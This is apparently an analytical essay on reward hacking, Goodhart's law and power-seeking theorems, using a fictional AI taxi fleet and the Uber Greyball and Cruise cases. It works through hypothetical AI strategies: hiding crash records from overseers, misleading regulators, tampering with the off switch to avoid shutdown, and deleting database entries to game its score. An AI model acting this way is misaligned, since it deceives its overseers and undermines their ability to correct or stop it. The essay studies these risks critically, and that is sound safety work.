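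Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from that of the true reward (what the designers really want), both rewards rise at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can go no further in that direction. It then slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

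In this invented example, raising the proxy first increases the true reward and then reduces it. Suppose the company can raise its ratings by spending extra hours maintaining its cars ($x$) or badgering passengers for five-star reviews ($y$). An hour of either raises the ratings equally, so the proxy is $x + y$. Passengers dislike an hour of badgering half as much as they like an hour of maintenance, so the true reward is $x - y/2$. The most direct way to raise the ratings is to increase both activities together. At four hours each, the proxy is 8 and the true reward is 2. If the garage is then full, only the badgering can increase. With four hours of maintenance and ten of badgering, the proxy is 14 and the true reward is −1, which is worse than if the company had done nothing.

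Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random worlds with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in various proportions to make proxies that were closer to or further from it. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder, for example by shrinking a bonus for acting at random. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell.

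In the other four-fifths, optimizing the proxy fully produced at least as much true reward as optimizing it any less. That is better than a literal reading of Goodhart's law would suggest. But neither figure is an estimate for a real fleet, because designers don't write reward functions at random and a grid has no rivals to obstruct.

If the true reward rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop training at the top. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for doing so. The designers choose $\theta$, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward, and stop when

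$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance the policy moves}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{length of the proxy's arrow}$$

In the maintenance example, the proxy's arrow is $(1, 1)$, with a length of about 1.41. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 72 degrees, so the company should stop training when the gain falls below 1.34. The gain is 1.41 while both activities are increasing and drops to 1 once the garage is full, so training stops where the true reward is highest. If the managers had assumed that the angle was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.71, and training would have continued to the end while the true reward fell.

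Early stopping therefore requires the managers to know roughly how far their formula is from what people want. If they knew that well, they could probably have written a better formula. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge the true reward directly, even if this is too expensive to do throughout training. With a correct upper limit on the angle, their rule prevented the fall in every test, but it also lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. This is because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might start to fall, even if most would keep rising. If the limit is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

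### The same pattern without an AI

The pattern can arise without training or much intelligence. In *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, Millard-Ball (2019) modelled what privately owned self-driving cars would do in downtown San Francisco after dropping off their owners. Each car can park as drivers do now, find a free space on a street elsewhere in the city, go home, or drive around until its owner needs it. It takes the cheapest option. Driving around costs less per hour at lower speeds, so a waiting car saves money by seeking out congested streets.

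In the simulation, a waiting car's main rule is to turn at each junction into the street with the slowest traffic. It also avoids dead ends and streets so full that it might not get out in time. The cars do not communicate, but they end up on the same few streets and create the jam themselves.

Speeds fall below 2 km/h when 4,000 cars are driving around, which is fewer than 15 per cent of the cars that need parking at the busiest time. Cars that turn at random go about 5 km/h faster. At 2 km/h, an electric car costs $0.48 an hour to run, compared with an average of $2.94 an hour for drivers who now pay to park there. Driving around is the cheapest choice for 40 per cent of the 86,453 daily trips in the model. Parking is already free for another 39 per cent, while 13 per cent switch to free street spaces and 8 per cent involve sending the car home.

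The average cost of parking or waiting drops from $4.66 to $0.48 a trip. Using a standard estimate of how drivers respond to parking prices, Millard-Ball calculates that car trips would therefore rise by 98 per cent. Including the extra distance each car covers while it waits or goes to park, total vehicle travel would rise by 106 per cent.

These results depend on several simplifications. The simulated streets contain only waiting cars, not buses, cyclists or ordinary traffic, so real speeds would probably be lower. Parking prices and city rules never change in response. Under other assumptions about drivers' sensitivity to price and the cost of driving around, the increase ranges from 62 to 152 per cent. Millard-Ball offers the model as an illustration, not a prediction. He thinks shared fleets would partly ease the problem, though a fleet owner trying to cut costs would probably send spare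 cars to drive around or park in free spaces between the rush hours.

Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz, his university, that such cars "will have every incentive to create havoc". In the model, the cars' calculation leaves out the delays they cause other people, but a charge for time on the road would include those delays, at least roughly. Where parking costs $4 an hour, he finds that a charge of $3.52 an hour would be enough to make cars park.

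People running ride companies have also found plans like plan C. In December 2014, Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) describes how Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify officials from data in its app and keep them from getting rides. The company tagged 17 accounts, at least 16 of which belonged to government officials, and refused 29 requests from enforcement officers in two weeks. One city employee booked four rides at a concert hall within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber admitted using Greyball to avoid officials but said it had created the program to prevent fraud and protect drivers.

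On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its system failed to detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise's written report to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging. That same day, Cruise gave the agency a video that showed it, but did not correct the report. The company later admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

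It is less clear why Cruise did this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials. Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision, and they expected the video to show what had happened without further explanation. According to Fortune (2024), the firm concluded that Cruise officials had not intentionally deceived regulators, but it criticised the company's "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The conclusion about intent is hard to reconcile with the charge the company later admitted.

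Both cases show that a ride company can benefit from withholding information from its overseers, even when nobody wants to hurt passengers. They are limited evidence about an AI, because the people at Uber and Cruise had reputations to protect and knew what inspectors were for, and no single formula scored their work. An AI could choose plan C without resenting regulators or fearing embarrassment. The prospect of prosecution gives many people a reason to refuse such a plan, but it might not deter an AI. Cruise's omission also would not have changed the fictional fleet's score, because the formula does not include how serious a crash is.

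The authorities eventually acted in both cases. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the crash. Portland sued Uber within weeks of its arrival, but began investigating Greyball only in March 2017, after the *New York Times* exposed the tool. An AI that planned only a month ahead could have collected many months of high scores by then.

### Would more terms close the gaps?

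The company could respond to plan B by adding a term to its formula. Suppose it deducts one point for every per cent of requests that the fleet refuses, and that plans B and C each refuse 10 per cent. Plan B's score falls to 2.9, below that of the current service, but plan C's score falls to 16 and is still the highest.

The AI may also find a way around the new term. It could tell people whose trips are likely to run late that no cars are available, so they never make a request it would have to refuse. Greyball had a similar function, as Fortune (2017) reported in its account of Portland's findings. Hidden crashes are harder to penalise, because the company cannot deduct points for them if its only evidence of a crash is a record the AI controls. The company would need figures from a source the AI cannot influence, such as hospitals.

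New terms can also create new incentives. The company added the market share term to stop the cars from driving around empty, and that term now supplies 18 of plan C's 26 points.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who doubt that any list of obvious terms is long enough, base their claim partly on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human. The program is striking evidence of what an optimiser can find, but a simulator can fully reproduce the rules of Go. The researchers acknowledge in the same paper that outside games, learning by trial and error requires either a very sophisticated simulator or practice in the real world. Plan C is therefore harder to discover than a good move in Go, though the difference is smaller than it was in 2020, because language models have since learned a great deal from text about how companies and officials behave.

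To keep adding terms, the company also needs someone to notice what is missing. People would see at once that the cars were driving around empty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast that with a chatbot rewarded for making people happy, which finds that less intelligent people tend to be happier and gradually steers its users into a carefree life. It might take a generation for anyone to notice, if anyone ever did. Plan B is more likely to be noticed early, like the empty cars, because refused passengers complain. Plan C works by keeping evidence from the people who would object, so it is harder to notice, like the chatbot's influence.

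Some mathematical results support the view that gaps will remain. Karwowski and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that no proxy, apart from trivial ones, is guaranteed to be unhackable. They also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that a proxy with missing features can lead to arbitrarily bad results under certain assumptions. But these results don't establish whether the plans available to a particular fleet will make its proxy fail.

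How bad the failure is depends on how the formula's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which excessive optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If an AI is choosing among a million plans and the formula misjudges each by at most a point or two, the plan with the highest score will still be a good one. If the formula misjudges a handful by 20 points, one of those will probably score highest, however accurate the formula is about the rest. Adding terms to the formula makes the fleet safer if it removes those large errors, even if thousands of small ones remain.

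Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are less willing to rely on this. They argue that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can tell harmless gaps from those that lead to collapse under strong optimisation without a mathematical description of the gaps. They add that nobody can know in advance where the collapse will begin, so they want to limit how far developers optimise such systems. This is a good argument for caution, but it does not show that every gap is dangerous, and the company can examine some of its own gaps. Engineers could find plan B by running the AI in a traffic simulator and counting the passengers it turns away. They would not find plan C this way, because an ordinary simulator contains no rival companies, crash reports or officials to mislead.

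## Working out when power and continued operation raise the score

The plans compared so far cover a single month. An AI that also counts later months has reasons to care about things that aren't in the fleet's formula, such as whether it will still be running next year, how many cars it will have and who will write the city's rules. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises such reasons. He expected many intelligent agents to pursue a few intermediate goals because these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the five that Bostrom named: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, technological advancement and resource acquisition. Later writers, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, add power.

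### What the list means for the fleet

| Instrumental goal | For the fleet | An honest way to pursue it | A harmful way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Staying in service | Running so well that nobody wants to stop it | Hiding faults that would make managers stop it |
| Goal preservation | Keeping the score's formula unchanged | Showing managers that a new term would backfire | Giving managers false figures about the new term |
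| Cognitive enhancement | More computing power and more data | Asking for a larger computing budget | Recording passengers' conversations to predict their ratings |
| Technological advancement | Better sensors, batteries and software | Testing new sensors on a closed track | Trying unfinished software on public roads |
| Resource acquisition | Money, cars, charging stations and kerb space | Earning more by serving more people | Filling rivals' pick-up bays with idle cars |
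| Power | Influence over the city's rules | Sending officials accurate evidence | Threatening to leave the city before a vote |

Every goal in the table can be pursued honestly, so an instrumental goal is not harmful in itself. The thesis also depends on what "help" means. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that such arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. For an AI that pursues the fleet score, the obvious account is that money or data promotes the goal if having it raises the AI's expected total score.

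Keeping the formula unchanged is the least obvious item. Suppose the AI can find only plans A and B, plan A refuses nobody, and the managers propose the penalty for refused requests described earlier. If they adopted it, the AI would switch from plan B to plan A, which scores 4.1 fewer points a month under the current formula. An AI that judges its future by its current formula therefore has a reason to talk the managers out of the change.

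Philosophers disagree about how general this reason is. Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards preserving them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Both could be right, because an agent could lean towards keeping its goals without being rationally required to.

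In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a formal model of how an agent uses resources, which Thorstad (2024) explains and criticises in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the model, an agent divides its resources among regions of the world and tries to maximise the sum of the regions' scores. If it is indifferent to a region and can get more resources out than it puts in, it will strip that region whenever the extra resources raise the score elsewhere. Even if the agent cares about the region, but the region's condition can change the score by at most c, it will still strip the region when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

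Suppose the fleet's formula had a term worth at most 0.2 points for keeping the street outside a school clear. If using that street as a waiting area cut the mean delay by 0.3 minutes, the AI would fill it with cars. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He points out that designers could give a large weight to the region where people live. That would protect the school if someone had thought of it when writing the formula.

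### What a lower risk of shutdown is worth

Staying in service is the easiest goal on the list to put a number on. Suppose the fleet scores r on every day it runs and 0 on every day after the managers switch it off for good. Let p be the chance each day that they do so, and g the daily discount factor. Each further day multiplies the score by g and by 1 − p, the chance that the managers leave the fleet on, so the expected total is

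$$r + g(1-p)\,r + g^2(1-p)^2\,r + \dots = \frac{r}{1 - g(1-p)}$$

The fleet runs for about 100 days on average if the daily risk is 1 per cent, and about 1,000 days if it is 0.1 per cent. The table shows how this difference affects the total score of an AI that scores 5 points a day.

| Discount factor g | Expected total at p = 1% | Expected total at p = 0.1% | Effect of the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
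| 0 | 5 | 5 | No gain |
| 0.9 | 45.9 | 49.6 | About 8 per cent more |
| 0.999 | 455 | 2,501 | About 5.5 times as much |
| 1 | 500 | 5,000 | 10 times as much |

An AI that counts only today's score gains nothing from lowering the chance that it is switched off tomorrow. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, most of the total score comes from the next three weeks, which the fleet would probably survive anyway. With a factor of 0.999, most of it comes from later days, which the fleet will reach only if nobody switches it off.

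No term in this sum represents hostility. Two AIs with the same formula and no feelings about the managers would treat the off switch very differently if one had a factor of 0.9 and the other had a factor of 0.999.

By the same sum, the AI would give up at most 7 per cent of its daily score to cut its daily risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent if its factor was 0.9, 82 per cent if it was 0.999, and 90 per cent if it was 1. At 0.999 that is about 4.1 of its 5 points, so it would accept four more minutes of delay on the average trip. The same percentages apply if the AI could reduce the risk by tampering with the off switch, but the managers might discover this and shut the fleet down at once. Tampering would raise its expected score if the chance of discovery was below 82 per cent at a factor of 0.999, or below 7 per cent at 0.9.

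But the AI may have an easier way to lower the risk of being switched off. Managers rarely switch off a fleet that works well, so the same incentive could lead the AI to fix the cars' brakes promptly and answer complaints. The incentive becomes dangerous when managers want to stop the fleet for a reason that the score does not count, such as the two-day inspection in the earlier example.

The incentive can reverse, because it depends on what the AI scores while it is off. If that is u points a day instead of 0, the r in the formula becomes r − u. If the managers let a parked fleet keep its 4.8 stars, the AI scores 8 points a day while off, compared with 5 while running normally. It would then gain by getting itself switched off, perhaps by staging an alarming fault.

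### The theorem about optimal policies

Calculating the sum requires knowing the reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what can be predicted about a system without knowing its reward. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. Shutdown is a terminal state, which an agent cannot leave once it enters.

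Suppose the fleet must end up permanently in one of four states: shut down, serving the city centre, serving the suburbs, or serving the airport. The AI can either accept shutdown now or stay on and choose any of the other three. Suppose also that it is scored only on its average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1, so the rewards it collects on the way don't matter. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one, so staying on is best in three cases out of four.

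*Symmetry* lets the argument work without a random draw. One reward function, for example, makes shutdown best, with 9 for shutdown, 6 for the centre, 4 for the suburbs and 1 for the airport. Swapping the first two numbers gives a reward function that makes staying on best. The swap is legitimate because the two states have the same structure, in that the fleet stays put in either one. The four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, with the 9 on shutdown in six and on another state in 18.

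"Most reward functions" refers to this count. Turner and colleagues proved that, in every such set of rearrangements, at least as many favour the larger group of end states as the smaller one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened this result. If three separate swaps each turn a preference for shutdown into a preference for staying on, and no two swaps ever produce the same result, then at least three times as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown.

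They also dropped the assumption that the agent chooses the best option. In their version of the video game Pac-Man, going left leads to a ghost and death, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three. Another agent has a setting from 1 to 6 and dies only when it is 1. As with an optimiser, changing this agent's setting can redirect it from death to another outcome. The random agent is already more likely to survive than to die. The result doesn't cover an agent that chooses death whatever its settings.

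"Power" here means the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best future reward the agent can get from a state. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move in one step to any of three permanent states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Power in this sense comes from having options, and an agent can gain it without anyone else losing options.

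The theorem, like the sum, depends on the horizon. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the reward in the next state, so if rewards are identically distributed, shutdown and continued service are equally likely to be the better choice. The result about shutdown holds for a discount factor of 1. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, at factors close to 1, the best policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

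The fictional company can predict what its formula rewards by reading it, without using the theorem. An AI that scores 0 when off and 5 when running has a reason to keep running, even if other reward functions would give it no such reason. The theorem becomes relevant if training produces a goal that nobody wrote down, which the next section discusses.

### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad has written the fullest criticism of such theorems, much of it about how far they are from the conclusion people draw from them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that things such as money would help many agents reach their goals (*Goal Realization*), that many agents will try to get them (*Goal Pursuit*), and that many agents will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded (*Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*).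 Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

A proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown does not establish the third claim. Thorstad argues that shutdown avoidance mostly bears on a different question, whether people could stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them. This is correct, but the theorems' supporters can reply that resistance on a much smaller scale already matters. If the fleet's AI reports a false brake inspection to avoid two days off the road, it has not disempowered humanity, but its managers can no longer check it.

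Thorstad also objects to counting rearrangements. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one, and adding murder and blackmail to the list of possible crimes would not make him more likely to commit them. His upbringing did not give him random values, and designers don't choose rewards randomly either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

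*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the best answer. It considers only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards gives other goals that fit the training equally well. Suppose the fleet's AI never faced a permanent shutdown in training, and now encounters a switch that would cause one. For each goal that would make it accept the shutdown, there are others, just as consistent with its training, that would make it continue so that it can keep returning to some rewarding state. This count includes only goals that fit the training, but it is not a probability, because a training method may favour some of these goals over others, perhaps heavily.

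His Dreamland objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. In the fleet example, with nine kinds of sheep-counting and three kinds of service, Dreamland would be best in nine cases out of 12. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers can make an AI safe by adding enough sheep-counting states. But if a clever AI would see that these states are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

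Defenders of instrumental convergence should probably accept the second conclusion and make a case that doesn't depend on counting. An AI scored on rides gets nothing for counting sheep, however many ways it can do so, so the shutdown calculation gives the same answer as before. Dreamland weakens the claim that most goals favour staying on, but not the claim that this particular score does.

Thorstad adds that the AI in the models is a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. In the 2026 paper he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

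That is some evidence that language models understand instructions better than the machines in the old examples did. It is weaker evidence about what such a model would do if the score rewarded something else, because the model was answering a question, not running a fleet. A model can also understand a reason without acting on it. The fleet's AI could explain why padded arrival times annoy people while its formula rewarded it for padding them.

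Thorstad accepts that AI systems may have somewhat faulty goals, such as valuing green tea slightly too much. He says the argument needs an AI that puts far too little weight on people losing control, or wants something else so much that it outweighs that loss. An AI that pursued the fleet's formula to the letter would fit the first description, since the formula gives human control a weight of zero. But Thorstad doubts that any training method would produce such a literal-minded AI.

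### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

Gallow grants more than Thorstad does. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, assumes for the sake of argument that her desires are random, and uses decision theory to work out which choices she would probably make. He calls a choice convergent if she is more likely than chance to make it, so a probability of 26 per cent would count if she had four options. Even by this low standard, he finds only three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such.

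His answer differs from that of the four-state example because staying on leaves three end states open there, so random desires favour it three times out of four. If staying on led to only one fixed future, random desires would favour it and shutdown equally often. Random desires are biased towards survival only when it keeps more options open than shutdown does.

Gallow's other objection is that pursuing something useful can have drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind or gather resources would delay the milk. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who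 calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about Sia's desires.

The milk example is persuasive partly because its horizon is so short. The fleet's AI collects a score every day, and two days spent building charging stations might raise that score for years. A station that raised the daily score by 0.1 points forever would be worth only one point in total with a discount factor of 0.9, but 100 points with a factor of 0.999. Gallow's general point still holds, because the AI must compare those 100 points with what it could have gained by building something else.

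*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to overrule an AI is a disadvantage for agents with many different goals. It replies that Gallow's own analysis still finds biases towards preserving desires and keeping choices open. This reply is modest, because the paper concedes that the size of those biases is an open question.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a better one. He models an agent that follows a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome and maximises its expected utility. He draws the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options. For example, getting more cars and getting the mayor's attention might each open up futures for the fleet's AI that the other closes,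 and nobody can say which it will choose without knowing its goal.

Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal, while an agent choosing between cars and the mayor must give something up. Instrumental convergence is therefore less predictive for the AI systems that are easiest to study than for ones that do not yet exist. Tarsney defends only this premise of the argument for catastrophe and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

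### Why seizing power is seldom the cheapest plan

Crawford (2023), in an essay on the Roots of Progress blog, accepts that an AI cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, but denies that every plan to fetch coffee must therefore include taking over the world. He argues that only extreme pressure to optimise would produce such a plan. In his example, an AI whose only goal is to keep a button pressed builds fortresses around the button, then uses up the mass of another star to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Crawford argues that nobody would pay for a machine with such a terrible return on investment, and that the AI systems companies have reason to build will take that return into account.

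Crawford also questions the evidence from a hide-and-seek game in which OpenAI's simulated agents learned to lock away ramps and boxes, which Carlsmith counted as learning to acquire resources. Crawford points out that the hiders did not lock away the ramps until the seekers had learned to use them. But the fleet does have opponents, since rivals want its passengers and inspectors want its records. Its AI is therefore more like the hiders late in the game than like a robot fetching coffee alone.

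The argument about returns overlooks that the fleet's formula does not include money. Suppose the AI could spend $50 million of the company's cash on exclusive contracts and raise its market share by 10 percentage points. The company might never earn the money back, but the score would rise by 2 points a month. An AI that understands return on investment will apply the idea to whatever its score counts. The company could add profit to the formula, and its managers would presumably notice that $50 million had been spent.

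Crawford's argument is stronger for the extreme cases. Even a perfect service with the whole market would score only 30, and plan C already scores 26, so complete control of the city could add no more than 4 points a month. The remaining reason to seek more power is to make the high scores last, but the discount factor limits how much that can add. At a factor of 0.999, removing the last 0.1 per cent of daily shutdown risk would double the expected total, and nothing could increase it further. At 0.9, removing a 1 per cent risk would add 9 per cent. The total keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold cut in risk only if the factor is exactly 1, which resembles the case of the star-burning machine that endlessly pursues another decimal place.

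People who worry about convergence object to the proposal that designers simply avoid such extremes, because an AI that optimises mildly might build or hire another that does not. Crawford calls this "piling speculation on top of speculation". This possibility is less far-fetched for a fleet whose AI may write and run code, though no argument here shows that the AI would write code with a longer horizon than its own.

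### Law, markets and the fleet

A different objection is that the surrounding society makes cooperation worthwhile for the AI. The fleet needs a licence, insurance, electricity, people to clean the cars and passengers who choose to get in. If it breaks the law, the city can suspend it, rivals can sue and riders can leave. Selfish companies mostly keep their contracts under the same pressures, and a selfish AI might too.

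A long horizon strengthens this objection, because an AI that values continued operation also has a reason to avoid losing its licence. Suppose plan C scores 26 points a month until the city discovers it and closes the fleet for good at the end of that month, while plan A scores 8.8 points a month with no such risk. An AI that counts only the current month prefers plan C however likely discovery is, because closure doesn't affect that month's score. With a discount factor of 0.97 a month, about the same as 0.999 a day, plan A is worth 8.8/0.03, or about 293 points, and plan C is worth less than that if the monthly chance of discovery is above about 6 per cent.

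The chance of discovery varies by case. California suspended Cruise 22 days after its crash, which would be quick enough to deter this AI. Portland began to investigate Greyball 27 months after Uber's arrival. If such a scheme lasted 27 months on average, the chance of discovery would be just under 4 per cent a month and plan C would be worth about 395 points, so the AI would not be deterred. These two cases are too few to establish a rate.

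But law and markets work through quantities that a capable AI can change. It can lower the chance of discovery by controlling the records, reduce the punishment by influencing the officials who decide it, and weaken the threat from riders by removing the competitors they would switch to. At 1 per cent a month, plan C is worth about 655 points. A city that has closed its bus routes because the fleet is cheaper will find it hard to suspend the fleet, even if the evidence is clear. Cooperation was the best plan only while the other parties could make the alternatives score lower, and the AI gains by weakening their ability to do so.

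That reply has a weakness, because the AI must gather this influence while the law still binds it. Inspectors could find any record it forges, and rivals who have lost 95 per cent of their rides have a strong incentive to look. An AI that plans far ahead should therefore be wary of starting. Law and markets are a serious obstacle for a fleet that competes with many others in a city with competent inspectors, but a much smaller one for a fleet that the city can no longer do without.

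### Bad service, monopoly and loss of control

The harms in this argument differ greatly in severity, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Plan B, which refuses awkward passengers and pads arrival times, is *bad service*. It requires only a gap in the formula and a system that can predict late trips, and a horizon of one month is enough.

Plan C, an *abusive monopoly*, requires the AI to have authority over bookings, payments and dealings with officials, and the ability to predict how people will react. A longer horizon gives the AI another reason to entrench the monopoly, but the city, the courts and the company's owners can still break it up.

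*Loss of human control* means that they no longer can. This too has degrees. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who separates three possible meanings of "disempowerment": AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, people lose the ability to build a flourishing life, or people lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A city that is afraid to suspend its only transport provider may have suffered only the first, and the rest of the world could still help it.

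Carlsmith's argument concerns the whole of humanity. In the version that Thorstad reproduces, it makes six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and that plan and act towards goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems of this kind will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
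4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

In Carlsmith's original, each claim assumes the earlier ones are true. Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth claims. If power helps with many goals, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power, and systems with faulty goals will have that reason too.

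The fictional company fits the first two claims on a small scale, since it has built a capable system and expects to profit from it. The company's formula illustrates the third, because a fleet with rising ratings and few recorded crashes looks attractive to deploy whether it follows plan A or plan C. Plan C would be a local example of the fourth.

The fleet stops being a good example at the fifth. Controlling one city's taxis gives an AI no obvious route to controlling the world's governments, armies and power stations, and its score counts only that city's rides. To gain that control, the AI would need abilities far beyond running a fleet, or many other systems in other industries would have to seek power at the same time. It would also need a reason to continue after winning its market. The only reason in the formula is protection against shutdown, which is worth little unless the AI values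 the future almost as much as the present.

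## Judging whether training produces a system that pursues the score

The calculations about plans and shutdown all assume that the AI picks whatever raises the fleet's score. Whether the company would get such an AI depends on how its engineers build it.

A *planner* contains the formula and uses it to make each decision. It predicts the results of its possible actions, calculates a score for each and takes the action that scores highest. A *reward-trained policy* is adjusted during training by a separate program, which calculates the score and changes the policy's internal numbers so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. The policy itself need not contain the formula. An *adjusted imitator* first learns to do what skilled human drivers and dispatchers did in similar situations, and engineers then modify its behaviour, often with some reward.

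The planner pads every quoted arrival time by half a minute, starting on its first day, if it can choose which times to quote. The reward-trained policy does the same if it happened to quote some long times during training and scored better for them. The imitator pads about as much as the human dispatchers did, until the adjustment changes its behavior.

If the managers found out and deleted delay from the formula overnight, the planner would have no reason to pad the next morning. The other two would carry on as before until someone retrained them, because neither was using the formula to decide what to do. Engineers could use this difference to test which kind of system they have.

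The argument about competence applies most directly to the planner. It applies to the reward-trained policy only if training has made it behave like a planner, and to the imitator only as far as the later adjustment makes it do the same. Many real systems combine the designs, so engineers have to ask which part chooses the actions and where that part got its preferences.

### Whether a system trained by reward wants reward

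Alex Turner, who led the work on the shutdown theorem, has also made the best-known argument against assuming that trained systems pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he points out that in many kinds of reinforcement learning, reward only determines how training changes the system. A simple version of the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\frac{d}{dw}\log \pi(a)$$

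Here $w$ is one of the policy's internal numbers, $\pi(a)$ is the probability it gave to the action it took, $r$ is the reward that followed, $b$ is the average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose a car can brake early or late for a cyclist, and the probability of braking early is $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0$ the probability is 50 per cent. The car brakes early and earns a reward one point above average. The last factor in the equation is then 0.5, so with $\alpha = 1$ the new $w$ is 0.5 and the probability of braking early rises to 62 per cent. The update strengthens the habit of braking early without giving the car any information that a score exists or a goal of raising it.

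Turner describes reward as a chisel that shapes how a system thinks. On this view, the fleet's AI might come to like smooth braking and short queues but have no interest in the score that produced those likings. The result also depends on what the AI did during training. If it never deleted a crash record, no update made deleting records more likely, even if doing so would have scored well. An AI that foresaw how a reward would change it might also avoid the reward, much as a person can stay away from heroin because they know it feels wonderful.

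Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

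If the paper in front of the camera works, the agent can get the highest possible reward for as long as the paper stays in place, so it has a reason to spend more and more resources on keeping people away from the camera. The fleet's equivalent would be an AI that deletes one entry from the crash database to test whether its score depends on having fewer crashes or fewer entries.

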